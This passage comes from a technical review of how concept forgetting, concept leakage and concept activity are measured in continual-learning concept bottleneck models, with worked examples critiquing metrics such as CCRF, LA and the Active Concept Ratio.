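After task 2, the only drop is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. After task 3, the drops are 0.20 and 0.02, which average 0.11. CCRF is the mean of 0.10 and 0.11, which is 0.105.

For the same table, average forgetting would use only the last column and give 0.11. The two measures can differ much more. If the concept neurons did not change until the last of five tasks, which cut every LA by 0.40, average forgetting would be 0.40 but CCRF would be 0.10, because three of its four stages show no drop.

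A drop is negative when later training makes the old concept neurons better at separating the old classes. For example, an LA that rises from 0.60 to 0.65 contributes −0.05. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as the concepts capturing more information. Gains on one task can cancel losses on another, so CCRF can be zero even when LA has fallen considerably on some tasks.

A model can get a better CCRF simply because its LA started low. A model whose LA falls from 0.90 to 0.80 loses 0.10, while one that falls from 0.30 to 0.28 loses only 0.02, although its neurons are much less informative at both stages. With twenty equally common classes, neurons that never carried any information would have an LA of about 0.05 throughout and a perfect CCRF of zero. Anyone reporting CCRF should also report the starting LA.

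The metric's name also doesn't match what it measures, which is whether the concept scores, taken together, still separate the old classes. Agrawal and colleagues say CCRF differs from ordinary forgetting because a model may predict the concepts correctly but forget how they relate to the classes. CCRF cannot detect that failure. If the concept scores are unchanged and only the model's own class layer has gone wrong, the freshly fitted classifier works as well as before and CCRF is zero. CCRF is also zero if the neurons for "webbed feet" and "red crown" swap places, because the new classifier swaps their weights.

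The published comparison used five tasks and a buffer of 2,000 images. Agrawal and colleagues call the 2022 method of Marconato and colleagues ICIAP. This method has the full list of concepts from the start.

| | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| joint CBM | 0.0929 | 0.0362 | 0.1450 |
| ICIAP | 0.0941 | 0.0362 | 0.1632 |
| MuCIL | 0.0444 | 0.0099 | 0.0172 |

On ImageNet-100, LA fell by an average of 14.5 points for the CBM's concept neurons and 1.7 points for MuCIL's. In another test, MuCIL's LA over all 100 classes was 0.77 at the end of training, so a low starting LA doesn't explain its small drop.

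Agrawal and colleagues suggest that ICIAP does worse because neurons for future concepts first learn something spurious and then have to change. The evidence is weak. The two methods differ by 0.0012 on CIFAR-100, and on CUB they are the same model, because every task uses the same 312 attributes and the ordinary CBM, like ICIAP, has its full concept list from the start. The CUB results therefore don't test how well a model handles new concepts.

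The CBM's CCRF is much smaller than its class forgetting. With the same buffer and number of tasks, its average class forgetting was 0.55 on CIFAR-100 and 0.40 on ImageNet-100. Some of the difference comes from the test itself, because the refitted classifier chooses only among the roughly 20 classes that were new in one task, while the model chooses among all 100. The difference is therefore not enough to conclude that most of the damage is in the class layer and that the concepts are largely intact.

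### Replay without concept labels

In a more revealing experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained MuCIL with and without concept labels in the replay buffer, then measured final average accuracy and LA over all the classes and concepts.

| | class accuracy, concept labels stored | class accuracy, not stored | LA, concept labels stored | LA, not stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7022 | 0.6722 | 0.7650 | 0.4511 |
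| CUB | 0.8137 | 0.7844 | 0.7914 | 0.1382 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.7970 | 0.7903 | 0.7722 | 0.5903 |

On CUB, leaving out the concept labels lowered the model's class accuracy by less than 3 points but its LA by 65 points. Class accuracy alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong, even though the scores meant to explain each prediction had lost most of their connection with the species.

This split is possible because MuCIL replays class labels, which keep training the concept vectors to predict the right class, but trains the concept neurons only on the current task. With no concept loss, LA on CUB is about 0.01. A joint CBM might behave differently because its class error passes through the concept scores. Replaying class labels would train those scores to keep separating the classes, whether or not they still matched the concept labels. LA could then stay high even if the model's explanations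 had become false.

### Class information in the size of a score

This is possible because a concept score can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose gulls, cormorants and ducks are all labeled as having webbed feet, and a model whose only concept neuron is for webbed feet gives them logits of 1, 2 and 3. A linear classifier can separate all three using the class scores in the last three columns, where $z$ is the logit.

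| | logit $z$ | probability | thresholded at 0.5 | gull: 0 | cormorant: $z-1.5$ | duck: $2z-4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gull | 1 | 0.73 | present | **0** | −0.5 | −2 |
| cormorant | 2 | 0.88 | present | 0 | **0.5** | 0 |
| duck | 3 | 0.95 | present | 0 | 1.5 | **2** |

The concept neuron gets every label right and LA is 100%, but the concept is the same for all three birds. If the researcher thresholds the scores first, the classifier receives the same input for each bird and its accuracy falls to chance, about 33%, so the other 67 points are leakage.

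Suppose a later task moves all three logits to 2. The neuron still labels every bird correctly, but LA drops from 100% to 33%, which CCRF would count as a loss of 0.67. The model has kept the concept and lost only the differences between logits that encoded the species. Training could also preserve those differences while the neuron stopped responding to feet, and CCRF would then stay near zero.

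Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how such a code could arise with two concepts. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails. A network trained jointly on concepts and classes can learn to score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and the other way round for dogs. This barely affects the concept error but greatly reduces the class error.

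Their results on CUB suggest that this happens in practice. A CBM trained in sequence got all 112 concepts right on 46.1% of images and the species right on 73.9%. A joint model with a moderate weight on the concept error ($\lambda=0.1$) did about as well on the concepts, at 47.9%, but got 82.7% of the species right. With $\lambda=0.01$, the joint model got all the concepts right on only 0.1% of images but still got 82.1% of the species right. The 0.1% is less bad than it looks, because a model that gets 3% of labels wrong, as the joint CBM of Koh and colleagues did, makes more than three mistakes per bird on average and so will get every concept right on very few birds.

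High class accuracy doesn't prove leakage, either. Havasi and colleagues also built a model that passes only yes-or-no concepts to the class layer and predicts each concept using the ones before it. It got all the concepts right on 81.4% of images and the species right on 81.7%, within about a point of the leaky models.

Concept scores can carry extra information about the class even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network on the rest to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were absent from every image, and the network was given no information about the later task. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. The second network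 was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the concept labels were useless for this task.

This is because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". Even when every image is on the same side, the distances differ and partly indicate where each image lies among the others. The "is a 4" score roughly followed the main direction of variation in the digits, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

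How much extra information about the class the concept scores carry depends on their form. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true labels of three concepts predicted a two-way class with 74.5% accuracy. Concept scores from a network with unrestricted outputs gave 95.9%, and restricting the outputs to the range from 0 to 1 lowered this to 89.5%. LA uses unrestricted scores, so it should not be compared with figures computed from probabilities.

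### Wide bottlenecks and random concepts

The toy example has one concept neuron, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' models end with 925 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, 641 for the 100 classes of ImageNet-100 and 312 for the 200 species of CUB. With that many neurons, the classes can be easy to separate even if the concepts are meaningless.

Suppose the concept scores are weighted sums of the features, $Vh$ for a feature vector $h$ and a weight matrix $V$. A linear classifier with weights $U$ on these scores computes $U(Vh)=(UV)h$, so it is also a linear classifier on the features. If $V$ has as many independent rows as there are features, some choice of $U$ reproduces any linear classifier on the features, whatever the concepts are supposed to mean. LA then measures how easily the features separate the classes, like the class probes Davari and colleagues used. With fewer independent rows,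 the scores lose some of the information in the features, but often not much.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. They replaced the concepts in a linear CBM with random strings such as "yeoxs", and separately with terms from Roman law. Both versions still classified ImageNet-100 with more than 85% accuracy. The problem affects designs such as the Label-Free CBM, one of Agrawal and colleagues' baselines. MuCIL's neurons are not a linear function of a single feature vector, so the algebra doesn't directly apply to it.

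Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear step to the part of the network that computes the concepts, which prevents the two layers from collapsing into one. They say that accuracy then faithfully reflects how relevant the concepts are. This seems too strong as a general claim, because Mahinpei and colleagues' digit networks leaked despite having non-linear layers. Their other recommendation, that every study compare its concepts with an irrelevant set, is more useful here.

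Mahinpei and colleagues made this kind of comparison with images of digits. They drew random boundaries through the space of images and used the side an image fell on as a "concept". They then predicted whether the digit was even, either from the true yes-or-no labels of these concepts or from a network's soft scores for them.

| number of random concepts | accuracy from yes-or-no labels | accuracy from soft scores |
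|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 5 | 72.19% | 80.62% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

Predicting the class from a hundred meaningless concepts came within 7 percentage points of the 99% accuracy that a similar network reached from the pixels. Thresholding removed much of the advantage, but accuracy stayed far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Thresholding helps even less with per-class labels. If each of 100 classes is randomly labeled "present" or "absent" for each of 20 invented concepts, the chance that at least two classes share a pattern is only about 0.5%, because there are 4,950 pairs of classes and about a million possible patterns. A model that learned these labels perfectly would have an LA of 100% on thresholded scores. That would be a poor reason to call the model interpretable, even though it would not be leakage in the strict sense, since the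 labels themselves contain the class information.

A researcher could get a useful baseline for LA by training a second model on the same sequence of tasks with invented concepts. The second model would have as many concepts as the first, and each invented concept would be shared by as many classes as the real one it replaces. The gap between the two models' LAs after each task would show how much the real concepts contribute. If both models keep an LA of 0.77, that score is little evidence that the first model has kept real concepts such as webbed feet.

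### Measuring leakage

Another way to get a baseline is to train the same classifier on the true concept labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) does this with a measure called LEAK, which is the F1 score of a linear classifier that predicts the class from the predicted concept scores, minus the F1 score of one that predicts it from the true concept labels. In the three-bird example, with accuracy in place of F1, the difference would be 100% minus 33%, or 67 percentage points.

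LEAK makes this comparison on limited sets of concepts, which matters when the labels are per class. If no two species have the same list of concepts, the full set of true labels identifies every species, so the second classifier scores 100% and the gap can never be positive. If the only concept is "webbed feet", the second classifier can't tell a gull from a cormorant, so any success at doing so from the predicted concept points to leakage.

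Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, avoid the problem by scoring concepts one at a time. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept $i$ is

$$CTL_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat{c}_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted score, $c_i$ the true label and $y$ the class. $H(y)$ is the entropy of the class, or how uncertain one is about it beforehand, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. For the three birds, the true label removes no uncertainty about the species and the score removes all of it, so CTL is 1. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), asks whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than their true labels do.

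These measures detect differences that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both had concept and class accuracies of 1.000. When they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model's class accuracy did not drop, while the other's was 67 points below that of a class layer trained on the true values. The second model also had higher CTL and ICL. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, with 0.72 on CUB. They also found that logits leave more room for leakage than probabilities do, which is another reason to be cautious about LA.

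However, a model can have a low leakage score without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed CTL for four designs. An ordinary CBM scored 0.0523, two designs with richer concept representations scored about twice that, and ECBM scored only 0.0017. The paper's explanation is that ECBM predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores don't need to contain class information. MuCIL also computes its class scores without using its concept neurons, so a low CTL for those neurons could have the same explanation.

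*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining each model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, which leaves the labels with no information about the image or the class. Any accuracy above guessing must then come from leakage. The Label-Free CBM leaked strongly on this test and a related one. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate leakage with information theory and find that it depends heavily on the number of features and concepts. Leakage may therefore change simply because the concept set grows from task to task. They tested their measure mostly on synthetic data. Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a measure called Irrelevant Concept Contribution.

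### When the extra information is legitimate

Thresholding every score would limit leakage, but it would also discard uncertainty that a user may want. If a gull is standing in water, its feet are hidden, and a score of 0.5 for "webbed feet" reflects the image better than a firm yes or no. Sometimes the class itself depends on this uncertainty. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) constructs a dataset in which one class can be detected only from the model's uncertainty about the concepts. A leakage measure based on yes-or-no labels would count this as a fault. To keep the uncertainty while removing extra information hidden in the scores, the paper proposes running the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and using the variation in its outputs to measure uncertainty.

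*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are usually incomplete and that a model restricted to an incomplete list will classify badly. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model on CUB with only 22 labeled concepts and 500 extra unlabeled neurons, and penalized the class errors it made when its predicted concept values were replaced with the true ones. It classified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for a CBM without the extra neurons, and the two models ranked the concepts about equally well. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest class weights were the same in both models, even though the larger model had 522 inputs. He calls this kind of leakage benign.

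Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, dispute the guarantee. The two conditions for benign leakage are roughly that the extra neurons hold all the class information missing from the concepts, and that the information about each concept stays in that concept's score. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a wrong concept can make the prediction arbitrarily much worse, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly.

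For LA, where the extra information sits matters more than whether it is harmless. If it is all in separate neurons, a researcher can leave those out and compute LA from the labeled ones. But adding spare neurons doesn't guarantee that the extra information will go there. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model on two of three independent concepts and found that the missing concept could be predicted from each of the two neurons with an AUROC of about 75%. Adding a spare third neuron lowered this only to 68% or 69%, still well above the 50% expected if a neuron held no information about the missing concept.

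LA and CCRF do not appear to have been used outside the paper that introduced them. *Lost or Hidden?* uses its own probe measures, including balanced accuracy and F1 for concept labels. Javadi and colleagues present CI-CBM's advantage mainly as class accuracy, with an average gain of 36% over other interpretable methods. MuCIL's CCRF of 0.0172 on ImageNet-100 can therefore be compared with little besides the two baselines in its own paper.

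## Is the concept still active?

LA tests the concept neurons as a group, so it can stay high after some of them stop working. A model with 925 concept neurons could stop marking "webbed feet" as present and still separate its classes using the other 924. Counting how often each neuron is active would reveal this. Agrawal and colleagues use such counts to calculate the Active Concept Ratio (ACR), the share of a model's concept activity that comes from the concepts introduced in one task. ACR is easy to confuse with the retention ratio, the share of once-active concepts that are still active.

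### Two ratios from the same counts

Take a set of images from task $j$, and let $n_k$ be the number of them on which concept $k$ is active, meaning that its score is above the threshold. If $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of concepts introduced in task $i$, then

$$ACR(i,j)=\frac{\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}_i} n_k}{\sum_{\text{all }k} n_k}$$

The retention ratio requires a yes-or-no answer for each concept on the whole set of images. A researcher might call a concept active if its score is above the threshold on at least 5% of them. Let $A_s$ be the set of concepts that are active after an earlier task $s$, and $A_t$ the set active on the same images after a later task $t$. Then

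$$R(s,t)=\frac{|A_s\cap A_t|}{|A_s|}$$

*Lost or Hidden?* calls $1-R$ the deletion ratio and applies it to features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of to named concepts.

Suppose a model learned concepts a, b, c and d in its first task and e and f in its second. After the first task, all four old concepts were active on a set of 100 test images. The table shows four possible results on the same images after the second task.

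| | a | b | c | d | e | f | ACR of e and f | active concepts | retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, d and f silent | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0.40 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| only c and d silent | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0.40 | 4 of 6 | 0.50 |
| only f silent | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 0 | 0.40 | 5 of 6 | 1.00 |
| c, d and f silent, a and b rare | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

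A model can have an ACR of 0.40 whether it has lost half of its old concepts or none of them. ACR can also double while the retention ratio stays the same, as in the last row. ACR adds up activations regardless of which concepts they came from, so researchers need the retention ratio to tell whether old concepts have stopped activating.

The number of active concepts doesn't show whether the original ones are still active. When *Lost or Hidden?* tested a replay method called DER++ on CIFAR-10 split into two tasks, more features were active on the first task's images after training on the second task than before. For example, a rise from, say, 100 active concepts to 110 could mean that the model kept all 100 and gained 10, or that it lost 30 and gained 40.

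### The published matrices

Agrawal and colleagues computed ACR for three models trained on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks: a standard CBM, a Label-Free CBM and MuCIL. Each model's ACR matrix has one row for each task's classes and one column for each task's new concepts. They argue that each row should ideally peak on the diagonal, because the concepts introduced with a group of classes explain those classes best.

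According to the paper, the standard CBM relies heavily on early concept sets and doesn't properly use later ones. The Label-Free CBM activates each concept about equally often regardless of class, so its concepts explain little about any particular task. MuCIL activates concepts strongly for the classes they were introduced with. It also activates older concepts where they apply, especially basic ones from the first task that many later classes share. It shows some bias toward the most recently introduced concepts, which the paper describes as a common problem in continual learning.

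All three models learned the same dataset, so the contrast between them is informative. Agrawal and colleagues also take a high ACR to mean that a concept set plays an important role in understanding the classes. But this doesn't follow, because a concept neuron can be active without affecting the predicted class, as in MuCIL.

The matrices also don't measure change. The formula has no term for training stage, and a bias toward the last concept set suggests that the matrices describe the models at the end of training. In that case, a weak column for the third task's concepts could mean that the model forgot them or that it never learned them. Distinguishing the two would require computing a matrix after every task.

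### What goes in the denominator

The formula above divides by the activity of all concepts. Agrawal and colleagues instead write the denominator as the activity of the concepts present in task $i$, and they define the concepts known in a task as those introduced in that task or any earlier one. Read literally, this makes the numerator and denominator the same sum for the first concept set, because no concepts came before it. That set would then score 1 for every model and every group of classes, unless no concept from the first task was active on any image.

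If the first column is always 1, the matrix is hard to reconcile with the ideal of a peak on the diagonal. In later rows, the diagonal entry can at most tie with the first column, and only when every older concept is inactive. Either the published matrices use another denominator, or the "strong diagonal" ignores the first column. Dividing by the total activity of all the concepts the model knows when it is tested would avoid the problem, because each row would then add up to 1 and the columns would be comparable.

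Neither version is useful for CUB, because all 312 concepts are available from the first task and every later concept set is empty. The first set scores 1 and the others score 0, whatever the model has learned or forgotten.

### What chance and the labels predict

An ACR value means little without knowing what an uninformative model would score. If every known concept is equally likely to be active on any image, ACR depends only on how many concepts each task introduced. For CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, Agrawal and colleagues list the cumulative number of known concepts as 257, 460, 638, 798 and 925. The second task therefore introduced 203 concepts, and its random score under the literal formula is 203/460, or 0.44.

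The paper also gives totals that count a concept again in each later task that uses it: 257, 527, 794, 1,046 and 1,309. Each increase is the number of concepts, new or old, that the next task's classes use. The second task's classes use 270, of which 203 are new. If each of the 270 were present equally often, a model that matched its labels perfectly would have a diagonal value of 203/270, or 0.75.

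| task | new concepts | concepts its classes use | random, literal formula | random, divided by all 925 | diagonal expected from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | 257 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 203 | 270 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 178 | 267 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 160 | 252 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 127 | 263 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

With either denominator, a model with random activity appears to rely most on early concepts, and the rows of its matrix are identical. Some of the standard CBM's apparent reliance on early concepts could therefore come from the sizes of the concept sets. These values can't be subtracted directly from the published matrices, which have ten tasks, but the same calculation would work with the ten-task counts.

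Even a perfect model's diagonal should fall from 1.00 to about 0.48, because later classes reuse more old concepts. The label-based figures are probably a little high, because a concept that returns in later tasks, such as "an animal", tends to apply to many classes and so accounts for more activations than a concept that only one class uses. Anyone with the full lists could avoid the approximation by using the concept labels in the ACR formula instead of the model's predictions.

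A low rate of false activations can move ACR much closer to its random value. Suppose an image from the fifth task has 13 concepts, divided between new and old as in the table. If the model detects all 13 but also activates 2% of the other 912, it adds about 18 false activations, most of them for old concepts, and ACR for the new set drops from 0.48 to 0.28.

Near-duplicate concepts can instead raise ACR. The concepts that Agrawal and colleagues list for the American bullfrog in ImageNet-100 include both "a webbed foot" and "large, webbed hind feet". If the first came from an earlier task and the second were new, a model could raise the new set's ACR by detecting the same feature under a second name.

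### How the threshold changes the answer

Suppose a "webbed feet" neuron scores 100 gull photographs after the first task, giving 50 of them 0.9, 30 of them 0.7 and 20 of them 0.4. Training on the second task then lowers every score by 0.25.

| threshold | active after task 1 | active after task 2 | loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

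The neuron still ranks the photographs in the same order, so it separates them as well as before. This is calibration drift, in which the same score comes to reflect different evidence. The retention ratio also depends on a second cut-off, the minimum share of images on which a concept must be active. With a score threshold of 0.5, the concept counts as retained if it must be active on 40% of the photographs, but not if it must be active on 60%.

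A score threshold of 0.5 is a natural choice for a neuron trained on yes-or-no labels. It is arbitrary for neurons trained to reproduce an image-text model's similarity scores, as in the method of Ji and colleagues, because no particular score separates "present" from "absent".

One alternative is to give each concept its own threshold. *Lost or Hidden?* counts a feature as active on an image if its activation exceeds its mean over the task's training images, and as active for the task if this happens on a large enough share of them. The results were consistent across six choices of that share. In the gull example, the mean after the first task is 0.74, and 50 photographs score above it. After the second task, no photographs score above 0.74, but the same 50 score above the recalculated mean of 0.49. Recalculating the mean removes the effect of drift, but a neuron whose scores had all shrunk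 to a hundredth of their old size would still count as active.

Percentile thresholds have a similar weakness. *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (2026) matches a model's neurons to concepts and discards noisy matches by keeping only those with similarity scores above a chosen percentile. If a researcher used such a rule to count active concepts, always treating the top 10% of scores as active, the number of active concepts could never fall. She could still see which concepts had dropped out of the top 10%, but not a general decline in scores.

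Activity is therefore worth reporting at two thresholds, the one a user sees and one chosen again after each task using labeled validation images. If activity falls only at the first threshold, the likely cause is calibration drift. The user still gets a wrong explanation, but resetting the threshold may fix it.

### How training shifts the scores

MuCIL's own training could cause calibration drift as the list of concepts grows. Let $p$ be the share of known concepts that are present in an image. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the error on each present concept by $1-p$ and the error on each absent one by $p$ . Suppose the evidence in an image gives a concept a probability $q$ of being present. The score $s$ that minimizes the expected error is then

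$$s=\frac{(1-p)\,q}{(1-p)\,q+p\,(1-q)}$$

This score is above 0.5 whenever $q$ is greater than $p$. If 13 concepts are present in each image, $p$ is 5.1% when the model knows 257 concepts and 1.4% when it knows 925. For a concept with a 3% chance of being present, the ideal score rises from 0.37 to 0.68. At a threshold of 0.5, the concept becomes active even though the evidence for it is just as weak as before.

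A real network will follow this formula only roughly. Still, the weighting raises activity as training proceeds, so it could hide fading concepts and improve the retention ratio. It would also produce more of the false alarms that pull ACR toward its random value.

Other methods try to keep the scores stable. Javadi and colleagues add a distillation loss, which penalizes the new concept layer when its outputs move too far from the previous layer's saved outputs. Because the loss acts directly on the scores, it should help with activity at a fixed threshold as well as with ranking. It may also preserve the earlier layer's mistakes.

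Scores can also be miscalibrated for only some classes. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model scores webbed feet lower in ducks than in geese, even when the feet are equally visible, and uses the difference to tell the two birds apart. A single threshold could mark the feet as present in every goose and absent in every duck. Their method penalizes concept errors that change the gap between the scores of two similar classes. An error in a concept that has the same weight for both classes doesn't change that gap, so the method doesn't penalize it. The method improves class prediction, but the activity counts may still be wrong.

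A model can also be trained directly to keep its concepts active. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that explains a language model's activations using a large set of learned concepts. A concept counts as active if it was among the strongest few for any token in the last million. Even under this very lenient rule, nearly a third of the concepts became inactive during a training run of 72 million tokens. An added loss term nudges the inactive concepts that best match the current activations toward those activations, which kept more than 90% of the concepts active.

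Reviving silent concepts makes sense when the concepts have no fixed meaning, particularly as the silent ones also tended to be less interpretable. With named concepts, the same technique could revive "webbed feet" by moving it toward whatever the current images contain. The retention ratio would then improve even if the neuron no longer detected webbed feet.

### When less activity is correct

A model first trained only on gulls and woodpeckers may learn to mark "webbed feet" as present whenever a bird has a yellow bill. If a later task adds blackbirds, whose males have yellow bills but no webbing, training should correct the mistake. Suppose a researcher tests the "webbed feet" neuron before and after that task on the same 100 bird photographs, 40 of which show webbed feet.

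| | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| active, feet present | 36 | 35 |
| active, feet absent | 24 | 3 |
| total active | 60 | 38 |

Activity has fallen by more than a third, but the neuron has lost only one correct detection, along with 21 false alarms. According to the labels, it should activate 40 times, so the new total is also much closer to correct. Anyone who used the first model's activity as the target would count this correction as forgetting.

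Comparing totals with the labels isn't enough, because a neuron that was active on 40 photographs without webbed feet would also have the expected total. For each concept $k$, a researcher can instead separate the correct activations from the false ones:

$$H_k=\sum_x a_k(x)\,c_k(x)\qquad\qquad F_k=\sum_x a_k(x)\,\big(1-c_k(x)\big)$$

Here $a_k(x)$ is 1 if the concept is active on image $x$, and $c_k(x)$ is 1 if its label is "present". A fall in $H_k$ on the same images is a loss, while a fall in $F_k$ is an improvement.

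Any errors in the labels also affect this comparison. The per-class list that Agrawal and colleagues use for "chair" in CIFAR-100 includes "a computer" and "an office", so the neurons for those concepts are counted as wrong when they are correctly inactive on a photograph of a garden chair. Their list for the American Crow in CUB includes a blue back.

In the CIFAR-100 lists, a concept is new only if no earlier class used it, so the expected activity of new concepts on earlier classes is always zero. Yet Ji and colleagues found that over a third of the images matching later concepts belonged to earlier classes. For example, if "webbed feet" is introduced with geese, a model that also activates it for ducks, which it learned earlier, is correct, but the class lists would count this as a false alarm. Some of MuCIL's bias toward its last concept set could be correct activity of this kind. Testing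 this would require checking the old images against the new concepts.

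## Has the concept been lost, or has it moved?

When the "webbed feet" neuron stops activating after a later task, the network may have stopped representing webbed feet, or it may still represent them in a form that doesn't activate the neuron. An activity count looks the same in both cases, but adjusting the readout can restore a concept that has moved, while the network has to relearn one that was lost.

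### How a readout fails while the information stays

Suppose a network represents each photograph with two numbers. After the first task, the "webbed feet" neuron uses only the first number and marks the concept as present if that number is above 0.5. The table shows three ways later training could change the activations.

| | after task 1 | turned by 90° | shrunk to a fifth | first number erased |
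|---|---|---|---|---|
| gull A | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0, 1) |
| gull B | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (0.4, −0.2) | (0, −1) |
| woodpecker A | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−0.4, 0.2) | (0, 1) |
| woodpecker B | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−0.4, −0.2) | (0, −1) |
| old neuron gets right | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| best new linear readout gets right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The old neuron performs equally badly in all three cases. After the turn, a new neuron could use the second number instead. After the shrinkage, lowering the threshold to 0 is enough. Once the first number is gone, no readout can distinguish gull A from woodpecker A, because their activations are identical.

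A smaller turn does less harm. If the activations turned by 30°, the first number would be 1.23 for gull A and 2.23 for gull B, and the old neuron would still get all four photographs right. The gulls' average would fall from 2 to 1.73, which is 2 multiplied by the cosine of 30° (0.87). Tsatsos compared this kind of prediction with his results for language models that had trained further on a stronger model's reasoning. If only the turn mattered, his old probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests. They kept 88% to 98%, so they lost less than the angle alone would predict.

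Training can also shift all the activations in the same direction. If it subtracted 3 from every first number, the gulls would be at −1 and the woodpeckers at −5, and the old neuron would not detect webbed feet in any of them. Adding 3 back would fix this. Palit, Draye and colleagues found such a shift in language models in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new biographies whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw that set again, and then slowly declined.

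Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse. The slow decline had a different cause. In a simplified model, Palit and colleagues traced it to small changes specific to each fact. As these accumulated, subtracting the common shift helped less and less. A single measurement during the collapse would have made the facts look lost, so it is worth measuring concepts at several points during a task as well as at its end.

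### A fixed reference for each task

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues try to separate lost information from moved information in image networks. Their networks have no labeled concepts, so they use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as substitutes. An SAE rewrites a network's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Theirs has twice as many features as there are activations and keeps about ten active per image. The procedure has four steps:

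1. After the network learns a task, train an SAE on its activations for that task's images, then freeze the SAE.
2. After a later task, run the same images through the changed network and feed the new activations into the frozen SAE.
3. Fit a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones.
4. Feed the mapped activations into the same SAE.

If $h_t(x)$ is the activation vector for image $x$ after the original task and $h_{t+s}(x)$ is the vector $s$ tasks later, the map consists of the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that minimize the average of

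$$\lVert W h_{t+s}(x)+b-h_t(x)\rVert^2$$

over the old task's training images. In the example with the 90° turn, the map takes (−1, 2) back to (2, 1) and does the same for the other three photographs. Filus and colleagues then apply the map to test images that played no part in fitting it.

A feature again counts as active if it exceeds its training-set mean often enough, here on at least 5% of the task's images. Every feature that was active after the original task then has one of these outcomes:

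| outcome | active in the new activations | active after mapping | F1 of a new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| retained | yes | | |
| recovered | no | yes | |
| decodable | no | no | above 0 |
| lost | no | no | 0 |

The fifth category, "seemingly deleted", includes every feature that is inactive in the new activations, regardless of the results of later tests. The classifier is a refitted probe for a single feature that predicts from the new activations whether that feature was above zero on the same image after the original task.

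### What became of the features

Filus and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network, on three sequences of tasks. The first split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each. The second split 40 Tiny-ImageNet classes into two tasks of 20, and the third had ten Tiny-ImageNet tasks of 20 classes each. At test time, they specified which task each image came from.

The comparison covered four training methods. Plain training (SGD) does nothing to prevent forgetting. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the network's outputs for earlier tasks. DER++ replays stored images from earlier tasks and penalizes departures from the outputs saved with them.

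In most of the two-task experiments, fewer of the original features were active after the second task, but the linear map restored many of them. The deletion ratio (1 minus the retention ratio) was highest for plain training and EWC. For LwF on Tiny-ImageNet, mapping reduced it almost to zero. Over ten tasks, deletion grew as training went on, and mapping reduced it less for DER++ than for LwF. The classifiers also became worse at predicting features under plain training and DER++ but hardly changed under LwF, and no feature met the definition of "lost".

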